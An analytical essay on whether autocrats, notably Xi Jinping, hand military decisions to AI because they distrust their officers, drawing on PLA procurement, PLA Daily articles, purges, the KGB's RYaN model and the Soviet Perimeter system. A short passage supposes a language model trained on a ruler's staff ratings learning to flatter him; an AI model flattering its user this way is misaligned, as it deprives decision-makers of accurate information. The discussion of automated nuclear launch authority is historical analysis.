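The war in Ukraine may offer the best comparison for now, because a democracy and an autocracy are fighting on the same battlefield and jamming each other's drones. If military pressure matters most, both should hand the same tasks to software at about the same pace, and engineers on each side can look for evidence of this in the drones they capture. But with only two countries, researchers cannot separate the effect of regime type from that of size or wealth. The two armies also copy each other, which would make their weapons look alike even if their leaders wanted different things.

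## What China's armed forces buy, say and do

Foreign researchers cannot see how much authority the PLA gives its software, but they can read many of its purchase requests, which it publishes so that companies can bid, and articles in its newspaper on how officers should think about AI. They can also work out who holds many of its senior posts. China is a party-state, so it is an imperfect test of what a frightened personalist ruler would do, though Xi has taken personal control of much of the party's power over the army.

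### What the PLA asks companies to build

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco and colleagues selected these from a larger set of procurement documents using a list of keywords and a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. They counted any document that might involve an AI system, hardware that could run one, or collecting and labelling data, so the total includes virtual-reality platforms and factory robotics as well as command software. The model also translated the documents. The researchers checked some of the translations, read a large subset of the requests, and concentrated on command, sensing, targeting, communications and cyber operations.

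Several requests concern decisions that senior leaders make. The PLA wanted software to predict social unrest, political tensions and natural disasters from news, social media and business data. In at least one request, it sought help for operational commanders planning a response to "major international and domestic events". For use nearer the battlefield, the PLA asked for a system that would automatically match intelligence from several sources to a target's location, and for one that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Checking 80 aircraft for five seconds each would take a person nearly seven minutes, so an operator will have to leave most of the detail to software.

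American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, fixing its location and identity, tracking it, choosing a weapon and a time, attacking, and assessing the damage. Most of the PLA's targeting requests covered the first three steps, and a few covered the last. In the example of the unknown ship, an officer would still choose whether to fire. This fits the view that rulers will keep the final decision in human hands, but it offers only limited support because the study largely left out requests for robots and autonomous vehicles, the ones most likely to include machines that fire by themselves.

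In their summary, Probasco and colleagues link the PLA's interest in decision-support systems to the perceived weakness of its officers, but in their conclusions they suggest only that it "may be particularly interested" in them for that reason. The requests they quote contain no complaints about officers. The purposes they report are faster decisions, more precise operations and handling more data, and they also found a persistent focus on finding American ships and submarines and countering American satellites. An army that feared the US Navy would want all these capabilities even if its ruler trusted his officers. The requests therefore support the substitution thesis no better than they support the view that regime type matters little.

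A few requests relate more closely to distrust. One was for an AI tool to screen the online activity of thousands of people. Another was for software to monitor mobile phones and score "personnel" by the number or severity of the dangerous websites they had registered on. Probasco and colleagues cannot tell whether the people concerned are soldiers or civilians. The websites include gambling, loan and adult sites, whose users are easy to blackmail, so the PLA may be looking for people whom foreign spies could recruit rather than for coup plotters. If it does use such tools on its own officers, though, AI will make them easier to watch, which gives a ruler less reason to replace them. The substitution thesis does not account for this use of AI.

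All this comes from public documents, which include no classified projects and no major weapons systems. Most of the contracts are small and many allow only three to six months for the work, which suggests that they are experiments and that the PLA does not expect all of them to succeed. The study does not count requests by purpose, so it cannot show what share of them concerns decisions. The documents have since gone offline, and Probasco and colleagues do not cite individual documents because they are sensitive, so the quotations are hard for others to check. The most serious limit is that the study did not try to measure whether the PLA adopted anything it asked for, and a request does not show that a working system exists.

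### What the PLA's newspaper tells officers

The PLA insists in print that commanders make the decisions. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) draws on more than 145,000 articles published in the *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, between January 2018 and June 2026. Lim's counts come from the roughly 57,000 articles that dealt with AI, command or party control.

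Lim searched the full texts for Chinese terms and for combinations of words that appear near one another. An article counted as asserting the commander's authority if it explicitly gave a human the final decision, or responsibility for it, with phrases such as "the commander decides". Nobody sorted the articles by hand, so the counts show how often the newspaper uses certain stock phrases. An article that repeats one in passing counts as much as an article that argues for the idea behind it.

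| *PLA Daily* articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles that mention AI or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Articles that assert the commander's final authority over AI | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Share of AI articles that assert it | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3 times |

Assertions of the commander's authority increased mainly because more articles linked AI to command. The number of such articles roughly tripled between 2018 and 2025, but the share asserting that authority rose only slightly. This looks like a settled position, with little sign of growing alarm about machines.

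According to that position, AI may process information, generate and screen options, and advise. A commander may give a machine limited autonomy but must keep the power to intervene. The usual justification is that only a human can bear the risks and responsibilities of war. Operational arguments of this kind outnumber appeals to party control by well over 20 to one. This fits somewhat poorly with the retention view, which explains human command by the ruler's wish for control.

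Lim warns against making too much of the ratio, because officers can use professional language for political purposes. When they defend the commander's authority, they also protect their own standing against algorithms or political officers. The articles may therefore partly reflect what officers want, which would make them a less reliable guide to what Xi wants. Still, the newspaper publishes nothing without official approval. Lim treats the articles as evidence of the PLA's public commitments and makes no claim about what officers privately believe.

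The newspaper and the purchase requests seem to conflict less than Lim thinks. In Lim's view, if AI is replacing weakened commanders, this contradicts the PLA's stated position. But most of the decision-support requests that Probasco and colleagues quote are for sorting information, forecasting or planning, and the newspaper approves of machines that help with such work. Its articles are decent evidence that the PLA does not plan to transfer formal authority to AI. But a commander's approval can be a formality, so the articles are poor evidence of who or what will make decisions in practice.

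### Who is left in command

Xi has meanwhile removed most of the commanders whose authority the newspaper defends. *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) describes two rounds of purges. In his first five years in power, Xi purged two former vice chairmen and two sitting members of the Central Military Commission. Around 2023 he began a second, much larger round and soon purged Li Shangfu, the defence minister and one of the commission's seven members.

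In October 2025 the party expelled nine generals, The Independent reported. They included He Weidong, a vice chairman of the party's Central Military Commission, and Miao Hua, who had run the commission's political department. Zhang Shengmin, the disciplinary inspector, replaced He Weidong as a vice chairman. The investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli followed on 24 January 2026. On 28 August the legislature removed both men from the state's Central Military Commission, which in practice is the same institution as the party's, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). The party's Politburo then expelled them from the party and the army, The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) reported on 23 September.

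That left Xi and Zhang Shengmin as the commission's only members. Lim had argued in August that Xi could reshuffle the commission at a single plenum, a full meeting of the party's Central Committee. A plenum held from 26 to 29 October 2026 raised Zhang to the Politburo but added no one to the commission, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). Mann (2026), in *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers*, counts 33 expulsions from the party on the last day of the meeting and reports that only two of the commission's seven seats were filled on 4 November. James Char, a Singapore-based specialist, told The Straits Times in September that he did not expect Xi to fill the empty seats before the party congress in late 2027.

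The purges extend well beyond the commission. Lin and colleagues, working with the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, built a database of generals and lieutenant generals. By February 2026 it listed 36 officers whom Xi had officially purged since 2022 and 65 more who were missing or possibly purged. Of the 47 officers who were full generals in 2022 or reached that rank later, 41 were in one of these two groups. The researchers identify possible purges mainly from officers' absence from meetings they should have attended, which can mislead. Wang Qiang, who led the Central Theatre Command, disappeared from view and then reappeared, though he later lost the post.

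### Who took over the purged officers' work

Xi has mostly replaced officers with other officers rather than leaving their posts empty and letting software do the work, which would be the strongest form of substituting AI for them. Lin and colleagues looked at 52 key positions in February 2026 and found that 11 had permanent holders, 23 had acting ones and 12 seemed to be vacant. They had no information about the other 6.

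By August newly promoted full generals had taken over key commands, although many senior posts still seemed to be held by acting or unconfirmed officers, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026). In November observers identified new chiefs of theatre commands, the regional headquarters that would run a war, from the insignia and seating at a meeting in Beijing (The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026)). These appointments are evidence against software taking over whole jobs, but not against inexperienced newcomers relying on it. They may even make such reliance more likely.

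Military exercises provide some evidence of how much the missing commanders mattered. In 2024 the PLA launched two large exercises around Taiwan, each within three or four days of the event that provoked it. By March 2025 Xi had purged several leaders of the Eastern Theatre Command, which faces Taiwan. The next large exercise, in April, began 19 days after the event that provoked it, and Lin and colleagues describe it as hastily organised. A new commander took over in mid-December, and the exercise later that month was more like those of 2024, though it still began 12 days after its trigger. Exercises with Russia fell from 14 in 2024 to 6 in 2025, and none of the 2025 exercises combined several branches of the armed forces.

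Lin and colleagues think the purges probably contributed to these changes, but the number of exercises varies naturally from year to year, and there are too few cases to be sure. If they are right, whatever planning software the PLA had in 2025 could not make up for absent commanders. Routine operations continued much as before, so the damage seems to have been worst in complex planning. According to the substitution thesis, this is also where a ruler would want a machine's help.

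Xi's tolerance of an almost empty commission has two possible explanations, neither of which requires AI. Lim suggests that he may accept a weaker army in exchange for a loyal one. Or he may have little use for the commission, because the Chairman Responsibility System, which gives the commission's chairman ultimate command, already channels authority through him and his personal staff. In that case, decisions have moved up to the ruler, which fits the retention view.

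### An AI commander in a laboratory

Public reports of Chinese command software tend to describe prototypes. Defense One (2025) mentions War Skull and Aiwu LLM+. War Skull, whose second generation dates from 2020, fights simulated battles in war games, and its usefulness in real ones is uncertain. A laboratory at the People's Armed Police Engineering University developed Aiwu, which combines language models with a virtual assistant to help people plan tasks inside a command system, but its existence does not show that any headquarters relies on it. The PLA has good reasons to hide systems that its commanders rely on, so the shortage of public examples is not evidence that no such systems exist.

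The boldest known experiment became public in May 2024, when a team led by the engineer Jia Chenxing described an "AI commander" in a Chinese journal. Chen reports in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* that the program has supreme command in large computer war games involving all branches of the PLA, but only inside a laboratory at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang. China forbids AI to lead its armed forces, on the principle that "the Party commands the gun", and only the Central Military Commission may mobilise them. Chen also reports that drones and robotic dogs at the front are getting more freedom to move and fire, while people keep command at headquarters.

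This division of labour is consistent with the *PLA Daily*'s position and fits the retention view well, but it is not distinctive to authoritarian states, since a democracy could divide the work in the same way. The leadership could also relax a rule that confines the program to a laboratory whenever it wanted.

The program's design is more informative. Jia's team modelled it on human commanders, including their experience, ways of thinking, personalities and flaws. A ruler who considered his officers incompetent would be unlikely to want a faithful copy of them running a war. A copy would be more useful for training and research, where a commander can be realistic and still make mistakes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the PLA is interested in machine command, but poor evidence that it wants to replace its generals.

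### One cause or two

Lim sees the purges and the turn to AI as two results of the same problem, which is that Xi wants to control an army whose competence he does not fully trust. On this account he is betting that machines can repair the damage done by his purges. (Lim doubts that the bet will pay off, partly because frightened officers may feed the machines false reports.)

The loss of He Weidong, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli cannot have caused the requests that Probasco and colleagues studied. Those requests end in December 2024, ten months before the party expelled He and more than a year before the investigations of Zhang and Liu. Probasco and colleagues also note that a government plan of 2017 already called for AI to support command and decision-making, about six years before the second round of purges. Xi's distrust of his generals could still have led to both the purges and the requests,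 because he was purging generals in his first term and may have doubted the others ever since.

Whether such doubts would lead Xi to AI depends on what he doubts, and explanations of the purges differ. Officials first blamed corruption, and some evidence supports this. Investigators looked into corrupt procurement in the Rocket Force, which controls China's nuclear missiles, going back to its creation in 2015, and Xi has purged all four of its past commanders. If corruption is the main problem, replacing corrupt officers with honest ones would solve it, and Xi would have no special need for AI. Tian Shichen, a former defence ministry official, told The Straits Times that removing corrupt people makes the armed forces more effective.

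The charges have since become more political. The *PLA Daily* accused Zhang and Liu of threatening the party's absolute leadership of the army and said they had "seriously trampled on" Xi's authority as chairman. Some analysts infer that Zhang had gained too much influence or that factions were fighting, and Char points out that protégés of Zhang and of Miao Hua have also been purged. A ruler who worries about powerful generals wants to depend less on any one of them. Decision-support systems would help him only to a limited extent, because they leave the generals in place.

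Lim also reports, without endorsing it, a suggestion that Zhang and Liu clashed with Xi over the pace of modernisation and argued that political deadlines could not produce an army able to fight jointly. This explanation would fit Lim's theory best, since a leader impatient with cautious officers might well hope that technology will be quicker, but it is also the hardest to check. Rob Pierce, another analyst Lim cites, thinks China's system constantly generates reasons to purge. If Pierce is right, the purges would have happened even without an AI boom, and the overlap between the two may be a coincidence.

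The evidence that Xi distrusts his officers is strong. He has promoted 35 officers to full general or admiral since 2020, and Lin and colleagues list 29 of them as purged or possibly purged. That record gives him reason to doubt his next choices too. The Warsaw institute OSW found that 22 of the 33 generals on the Central Committee missed its October 2025 plenum, compared with about one in nine of the other members and alternates. The party usually fills vacancies by promoting alternates in the order of a list, but that month it passed over every military officer on it.

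There is much less evidence that this distrust increases spending on AI. Researchers could look for such evidence by comparing branches of the PLA. The Rocket Force has lost all its past commanders, while the Air Force has lost relatively few leaders. If distrust increases demand, requests for decision-support systems should have grown faster in the Rocket Force than in the Air Force after the Rocket Force purges began. Even this comparison would need some care, because Probasco and colleagues did not publish counts by branch and a force that controls nuclear missiles may keep more of its requests secret.

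## Whether AI gives a ruler better information than frightened officers do

If Xi turns to AI because he distrusts his officers, he will still depend on them for much of its data. Software for planning an invasion of Taiwan needs figures on how many brigades, ships and aircraft are ready to fight, and officers report those figures.

A ruler might hope that AI would uncover what his officers hide. A brigade commander who admits that his brigade cannot fight may lose his post, a risk that a program does not face. Software can also compare more records than any inspector has time to read. If a brigade claims a month of exercises but drew almost no fuel, a program could flag the mismatch, and it could do this for every brigade in the army. This would be very valuable to a ruler caught in the informational bubble that Egorov and Sonin describe in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*. But officers also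 keep the fuel records, and an officer who secretly sells fuel has a reason to falsify them.

### When a ruler's beliefs come back to him as data

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI could leave an autocrat worse informed. Every government needs to know whether its policies work. Elected governments learn this from votes, opposition parties and newspapers, none of them very reliable. Autocrats suppress most of these sources and make do with secret police, petitions and official statistics. Machine learning seems to offer autocrats a substitute because it can estimate what people think without letting them vote or argue.

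A ruler's existing beliefs affect the data used to train AI. If the police train software on arrest records to identify dissidents, it will point them towards groups they already suspect. They will then arrest more people from those groups, and the new arrests will seem to confirm that the software was right. Farrell and colleagues accept that similar things happen in democracies, but there the victims can protest and sometimes get the software changed. In a dictatorship, protest is dangerous, and officials who share the software's bias have no reason to look for it.

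Skeptics' best evidence concerns reporting systems rather than AI. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an online disease-reporting system. When a similar illness appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local officials punished the doctor who first reported it and kept announcing no new cases until important political meetings were over. Xi also presented his campaign against rural poverty as a triumph of big data and AI, but later acknowledged that officials had moved villagers into city apartments to improve the figures. In both cases, the computers could process only what officials chose to enter.

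These cases are good evidence that a digital system does not stop officials from lying. They are weaker evidence that AI makes a regime's delusions worse, since officials in Wuhan did not need AI to lie.

Farrell and colleagues wrote shortly before ChatGPT appeared. An autocrat can now ask a language model for advice, and he could be misled in another way. Developers train these models partly on people's ratings of their answers. If a ruler's staff gave the highest ratings to answers he likes to hear, the model could learn to flatter him even when its data were accurate.

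### How purges could corrupt military data

Lim makes a related argument about the PLA. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear has good reason to report that his unit is ready, whether or not it is. Other analysts had already predicted that the purges would produce inflated reports and a misinformed leader. Lim adds that these reports also become data for the decision-support systems that might make up for weak commanders. The systems' forecasts would then contain the same false claims but appear impartial.

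The leadership knows that some units fake their readiness. In disciplinary rules issued at the end of 2025, the Central Military Commission warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". Lim found about 340 *PLA Daily* articles that connect AI with training data, data quality or related subjects, including 9 from 2018, 77 from 2025 and 71 from the first half of 2026. Some are technically sophisticated, such as a warning that software might direct fire at secondary targets because its training data were skewed. The Chinese term for data fabrication appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026.

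Yet Lim found no article about the risk of frightened officers corrupting the data that military AI depends on. The articles that mentioned both false reporting and AI were about civilian statistical fraud, enemy tampering or technical flaws.

Lim considers two explanations for this silence. Officers may see the problem but be unable to publish it, because that would mean blaming Xi's purges, or they may not see it at all. Public sources cannot settle which is right. Lim relies only on the first explanation, arguing that an army cannot deal with a problem it is not allowed to discuss in its own press. That goes a little too far, because the PLA could write about the problem in classified reports, or send out inspectors, without mentioning it in newspapers that foreigners read.

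The larger weakness is that Lim has no data on the reports themselves. Purges might even make some officers more honest, if they believed that investigators were punishing people for faking results. Much depends on whether a commander thinks it is more dangerous to admit that his unit is unready or to be caught pretending that it is ready. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* likewise warns that planning tools trained on censored intelligence could lead China to overestimate its strength in a war over Taiwan, but it too offers no data on how far this has happened.

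### What lying does to a readiness figure

An invented example shows how much damage such lies could do. An army has 1,000 units, of which 600 are ready to fight, and 95 per cent of those report that they are ready. The share of unready units that also claim to be ready is 10 per cent if the army is fairly honest and 80 per cent if its officers are frightened.

| | Honest army | Frightened army |
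|---|---|---|
| Ready units that report "ready" | 570 | 570 |
| Unready units that report "ready" | 40 | 320 |
| Share of all units that report "ready" | 61% | 89% |
| Chance that a "ready" report is true | 570 / 610 ≈ 93% | 570 / 890 ≈ 64% |

In the army with frightened officers, a ruler learns little from a report that a unit is ready, because the report hardly raises the chance above the 60 per cent for a unit picked at random.

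Training AI on these reports would not help. A program that labelled every unit "ready" would agree with 89 per cent of the reports, so engineers who tested it against them might think it worked well, but it would be right about only 60 per cent of the units.

Analysts who knew how many officers lied could work backwards to the truth. Let q be the share of units that are really ready. In the frightened army, the share that report "ready" is

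0.95q + 0.80(1 − q)

which comes to 0.89 when q is 0.6. But the answer is very sensitive to the assumed rate of lying. If the analysts think that 75 per cent of unready units lie, the same reports imply that 70 per cent of all units are ready. If they think 85 per cent lie, the figure drops to 40 per cent. In the honest army, a mistake of five points in either direction would change the estimate by less than three points. Fear therefore makes the reports less accurate and also makes them much harder to correct.

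Even a perfect correction would not show which units are lying, so someone has to inspect them in person. Surprise inspections of 100 randomly chosen units would usually bring the ruler's estimate within ten percentage points of the truth without any AI, as long as nobody had bribed or frightened the inspectors. Software could then learn from the inspections and suggest which units to visit next. The software would be most useful to a ruler who already had some honest people.

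### The KGB's computer and its informants

Soviet leaders had hoped for a computer's help more than forty years earlier, with VRYAN, the KGB's model of Soviet and American strength. The name comes from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". Writers also call the model RYaN, from "nuclear missile attack", and they use both names for a worldwide search for signs that the United States was about to attack.

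According to American intelligence reporting, the KGB began using the model in 1979. It contained about 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, based on factors that Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 people entered new data. The designers fixed American power at 100 and scored Soviet power against it. They thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60, and they treated 40 as the danger line. By 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997) also describes a computer-based KGB estimate from early 1981 that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War.

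The model's results were very unwelcome news, and the KGB reportedly sent them to the Politburo every month. This supports the hope that a machine will reveal what subordinates would rather hide. However, the results also matched what some Soviet leaders already feared. The analysts assumed that the United States might attack once it was far enough ahead, and the model's scores could not test that assumption.

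The KGB's search for signs of an American attack depended on people. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a closed meeting of its officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. KGB stations abroad received their first instructions that November. Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* describes some of the signs officers were told to look for, including unusually full car parks at the White House, big blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock, and museums closing to move their treasures. The final list, completed in 1986, had 292 indicators.

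Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, quote Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. He said that officers abroad had to report alarming information even if they doubted it, and that headquarters, alarmed by these reports, demanded more. CrimeReads' *Oleg Gordievsky, the Greatest Spy You’ve Never Heard Of* gives a similar account, in which Andropov was certain that his officers would find evidence of a coming attack, and so they found it. Elected leaders clearly have this problem too. The article compares the KGB officers with the American and British intelligence services that concluded that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, as George W. Bush and Tony Blair already believed.

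Lim expects Chinese officers to exaggerate their own strength, while Gordievsky's colleagues exaggerated an enemy's hostility. Both groups would be telling their superiors what those superiors expected to hear, so a ruler cannot assume that officers who report bad news are being honest.

Some of the evidence on RYaN points the other way. Vadim Bakatin, the KGB's last chairman, recalled that it came down to regular reports that one country or another was not about to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union. The KGB's experts also seem to have seen some of the dangers. In August 1984 they discussed the project with the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, whose foreign intelligence chief recorded the talks (Wolf (1984), in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*). About a third of the enemy's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so an attack might come without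 most of the expected preparations, and the experts wanted to list only signs that had to precede any attack. They also withheld the list from officers in the field and gave them tasks based on it, partly for secrecy and partly to avoid boilerplate. This may have made it harder for officers to report exactly what headquarters was looking for.

The indicators were never as precise as the model's scores. The KGB and the Stasi apparently gave them no numerical weights, according to Fischer in Schaefer and colleagues' collection, and the documents do not show how many signs were needed to predict an attack. Wolf later called the search a burdensome waste of time, but at the time he obeyed the KGB and built an elaborate East German version of it, and his service supplied the data despite his doubts.

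Historians disagree about RYaN's effect in November 1983, when NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Gordievsky claimed that KGB headquarters feared the exercise might be cover for a real attack. In 1990 the US president's intelligence advisory board called RYaN a major factor in Soviet fears. Fischer also concluded in a 1997 study that the fears were genuine, but acknowledged how much of the story about the exercise depended on Gordievsky's account.

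Miles drew on East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet documents and concluded instead that RYaN was still a research project in 1983. About a month before the exercise, the head of the KGB's foreign intelligence told the Stasi that the central decisions about RYaN had not yet been made. Miles also quotes Andropov's private remark in 1981 that the Americans were preparing for war but were unwilling to start one. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, finds Miles convincing and warns against relying on American files to establish what Soviet leaders believed. Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, also thinks that RYaN probably did not play a central part in a nuclear crisis in November 1983. Fischer has since conceded that most commentators, himself above all, were mesmerised by the stark tone of the KGB cables that Gordievsky published.

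Miles makes a strong case that no working computer system pushed the Soviet Union towards war in 1983, but the case that RYaN had no influence at all is weaker. Officers' cables could reach the leadership without a finished system, and Fischer cites Yuri Shvets, a former KGB officer in Washington, who said the cables went into the Politburo's daily briefing books. Historians still lack the KGB's RYaN report for November 1983, which might show what its officers made of the exercise. RYaN is therefore good evidence that fearful leaders can build their fears into a computer model and their spies' orders, though it is weak evidence that doing so nearly caused a nuclear war.

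### What sensors can measure

Lim accepts that the argument about false reports does not apply to all military AI. Software for targeting, image recognition or tracking submarines learns mostly from sensors rather than readiness reports, and radar data does not change when a ruler arrests generals.

Sensors can help a ruler check on his own officers. Satellite images can show whether a brigade left its base for the exercise it claims to have held, and counters on its engines can show how long they ran. But how useful sensors are depends on the decision he has to make.

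| Decision | What sensors can supply | What they cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to fire on an unknown ship | Its position, speed and probable type | What its captain intends |
| Whether to send a brigade to war | Where its vehicles are and how much they have moved | Whether its crews will fight |
| Whether to prepare for an enemy attack | Movements of troops, ships and missiles | Whether the enemy's leaders have decided to attack |
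| Whether to invade a country | The number and location of its forces | How hard its people will resist |
| Whether to trust a general | Where he goes and whom he calls | What he would do in a coup |

Sensors help most with decisions that a ship's crew or an air-defence unit makes many times a day, and less with the rare decisions that rulers make themselves. Farrell and colleagues suggest that Vladimir Putin invaded Ukraine because he misjudged Ukrainian morale and the strength of his own army. Better sensors might have exposed some of the Russian army's problems but could not have measured Ukrainians' willingness to fight.

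People also influence what software learns from sensors. They decide where to point the cameras, label the images that train the software, and often report whether a strike hit its target. An officer who is afraid to admit a miss can give a targeting system false data too, although a later photograph may expose him. Sensors also produce errors of their own. Vadim Zagladin, a senior Soviet official whom Miles quotes, complained that American computers often mistook flocks of geese for a Soviet nuclear attack.

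Accurate data also do not correct a bad theory of what the data mean. A camera could have counted the cars outside the White House more reliably than a KGB officer, but the KGB would still have had to decide whether a full car park was a sign of coming war.

This weakens the substitution thesis where it matters most to a distrustful ruler. He can use AI to track ships without relying much on his officers' honesty, but an AI assessment of whether his army could win a war still depends on it. Most of the PLA's targeting requests were for finding and tracking things, which sensors do well. Its planning software is more vulnerable to false reports, unless its engineers can train it on surprise exercises whose results the participants do not report themselves.

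## Nuclear launch orders and the fear of losing the leadership

A ruler who doubts a report about one of his brigades can send an inspector, but he would have no time to do so if nuclear missiles were minutes from his capital. He might be dead before anyone could ask him for orders. To be sure of retaliating, he has to decide in advance who or what will give the order without him.

### Always and never

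Nuclear weapons should always fire when the leadership orders it and never fire otherwise. Feaver called the conflict between these aims the always/never dilemma. Arceneaux (2023) explains in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that measures that serve one aim tend to harm the other. If a leader lets field commanders launch on their own, his weapons are more likely to fire after a surprise attack, but also more likely to fire by mistake or against his wishes. If he requires several layers of approval, unwanted launches become less likely, but an enemy may kill him or destroy the weapons before the launch is approved.

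Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add a third aim, which is to keep nuclear weapons under much tighter civilian control than ordinary ones. In a dictatorship, the equivalent of civilian control is control by the dictator or his party.

Every nuclear state must at some point give its officers the ability to launch, since the leader cannot operate the missiles himself. Arceneaux classifies states by when they do this. Under delegative control, officers hold usable weapons even in peacetime. Under conditional control, they receive them early in a crisis, and under assertive control, only late in a crisis, probably after heavy fighting. In each case, officers may be able to launch before they have permission.

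Arceneaux finds that assertive control typically results from political distrust of the army. China has historically stored its warheads apart from its missiles, and a political commissar releases them only on orders from the leaders of the Central Military Commission and the Politburo. This fits the retention view well. But Russia and North Korea appear to use conditional control, although their rulers also have reason to fear their officers. Both expect to face enemies with stronger conventional forces, and they might lose their nuclear weapons if they waited too long to use them.

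Coded locks, known as permissive action links, ease the dilemma by making a weapon unusable without a code from higher command. The United States offered the technology to Pakistan, which refused because it suspected the Americans would hide something in the locks to disable its weapons. Britain also declined it, because it trusted its officers not to launch without political approval. A ruler who distrusts his officers needs such locks more than Britain does, but he also has to trust whoever builds them.

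### Why fear of decapitation leads to predelegation

A launch code is useless if everyone who knows it is dead. Predelegation avoids this problem because the leader gives his orders in advance. Feaver and Geers point out that it costs almost nothing, whereas a communications network that could survive any attack would be prohibitively expensive.

The best-documented example is from the United States, where President Eisenhower authorised the armed forces in 1957 to use nuclear weapons when the "urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president. Between his administration and Gerald Ford's in the 1970s, up to seven senior commanders had authority to launch. One plan provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. In 1968, Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended changing it to allow a strike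 on only one of them.

A serious drawback of predelegation is that crews cannot tell whether their commander has permission to order a launch, because a commander who may have to act alone must hold everything he needs to issue a valid order. Curtis LeMay, who led the American bomber force, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. He was describing a first strike, which he seemed to think he could order himself.

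The drawback is worse for a ruler who fears a coup. He would be giving an officer control of nuclear weapons if he was killed or cut off, which is the situation a coup plotter wants to create.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggests that autocrats may accept more dangerous uses of AI in their nuclear forces because they might fear that soldiers who secretly opposed the regime would disobey a launch order. They would therefore want fewer people between themselves and the weapons. As reasons for doubt, Horowitz notes that leaders generally avoid limiting their own options in a crisis and that armed forces want full control over nuclear weapons.

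Horowitz still thinks, as he did in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, that a state's choice depends mainly on how confident it is that it could retaliate after a first strike. This would apply to democracies too, and two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have argued that the United States should build its own automated retaliation system. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, likewise think automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. Distrust of officers might still affect whether a frightened state gives advance launch authority to generals or to a machine.

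### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Union chose something in between with its Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, which was meant to ensure retaliation if an American attack killed the leadership. According to West Hawaii Today (2012), Colonel Valery Yarynich had the job of perfecting the system, which went on combat duty in 1985.

On 13 November 1984, the Soviet Union tested the system by firing two long-range missiles 40 minutes apart. American intelligence watched the launches without recognizing the test. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) explains what happened, based on interviews with people who designed and operated the system. The first missile carried a radio and, as it flew, sent a launch order to the second, which then left its silo and flew to a test area in Kamchatka.

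In a crisis, the General Staff, the highest military body, would first send a message to a radio bunker. The message contained part of the codes that normally prevented lower-ranking officers from launching missiles, and it allowed the bunker to act without further orders. Sensors would then check for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, such as radiation, tremors and changes in air pressure.

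If the sensors found such signs, the system checked whether it could still reach the General Staff. HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a wiki page, adds that if the line worked and 15 minutes to an hour passed with no more signs of attack, Perimeter shut down on the assumption that someone was alive to give orders. If the line did not work, authority to launch passed to whoever was on duty in the bunker. Command rockets would then fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the order to fire. Blair reports that the nuclear missiles could launch on that order without any action by their crews.

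Accounts differ on what the people in the bunker did. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, describes three duty officers. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, say the system transferred launch authority to a lower-level official, which implies that the official could refuse. Blair describes a small team that carried out "certain mechanical procedures" while everything else was automatic. If Blair is right, the team had little control over whether the missiles were launched. Horowitz notes that experts also disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed the system.

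On either account, Perimeter was an ingenious answer to the always/never dilemma. The bunker crew could not launch on an ordinary day, because they lacked the codes and the system was off. They could launch only if the General Staff had switched the system on, something had exploded and the line had gone dead. A coup that only cut the telephone lines would therefore not have given them the power to launch.

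Blair compares this with the American arrangement, which relied less on technology and gave more commanders the authority to launch. The contrast partly supports the substitution thesis, since both governments feared decapitation and the authoritarian one relied more on machines. But it covers only two countries, and the details of Soviet control fit the thesis poorly. The General Staff held the unlocking codes and turned the system on. Soviet leaders would hardly have allowed this if they had built Perimeter mainly because they distrusted their generals.

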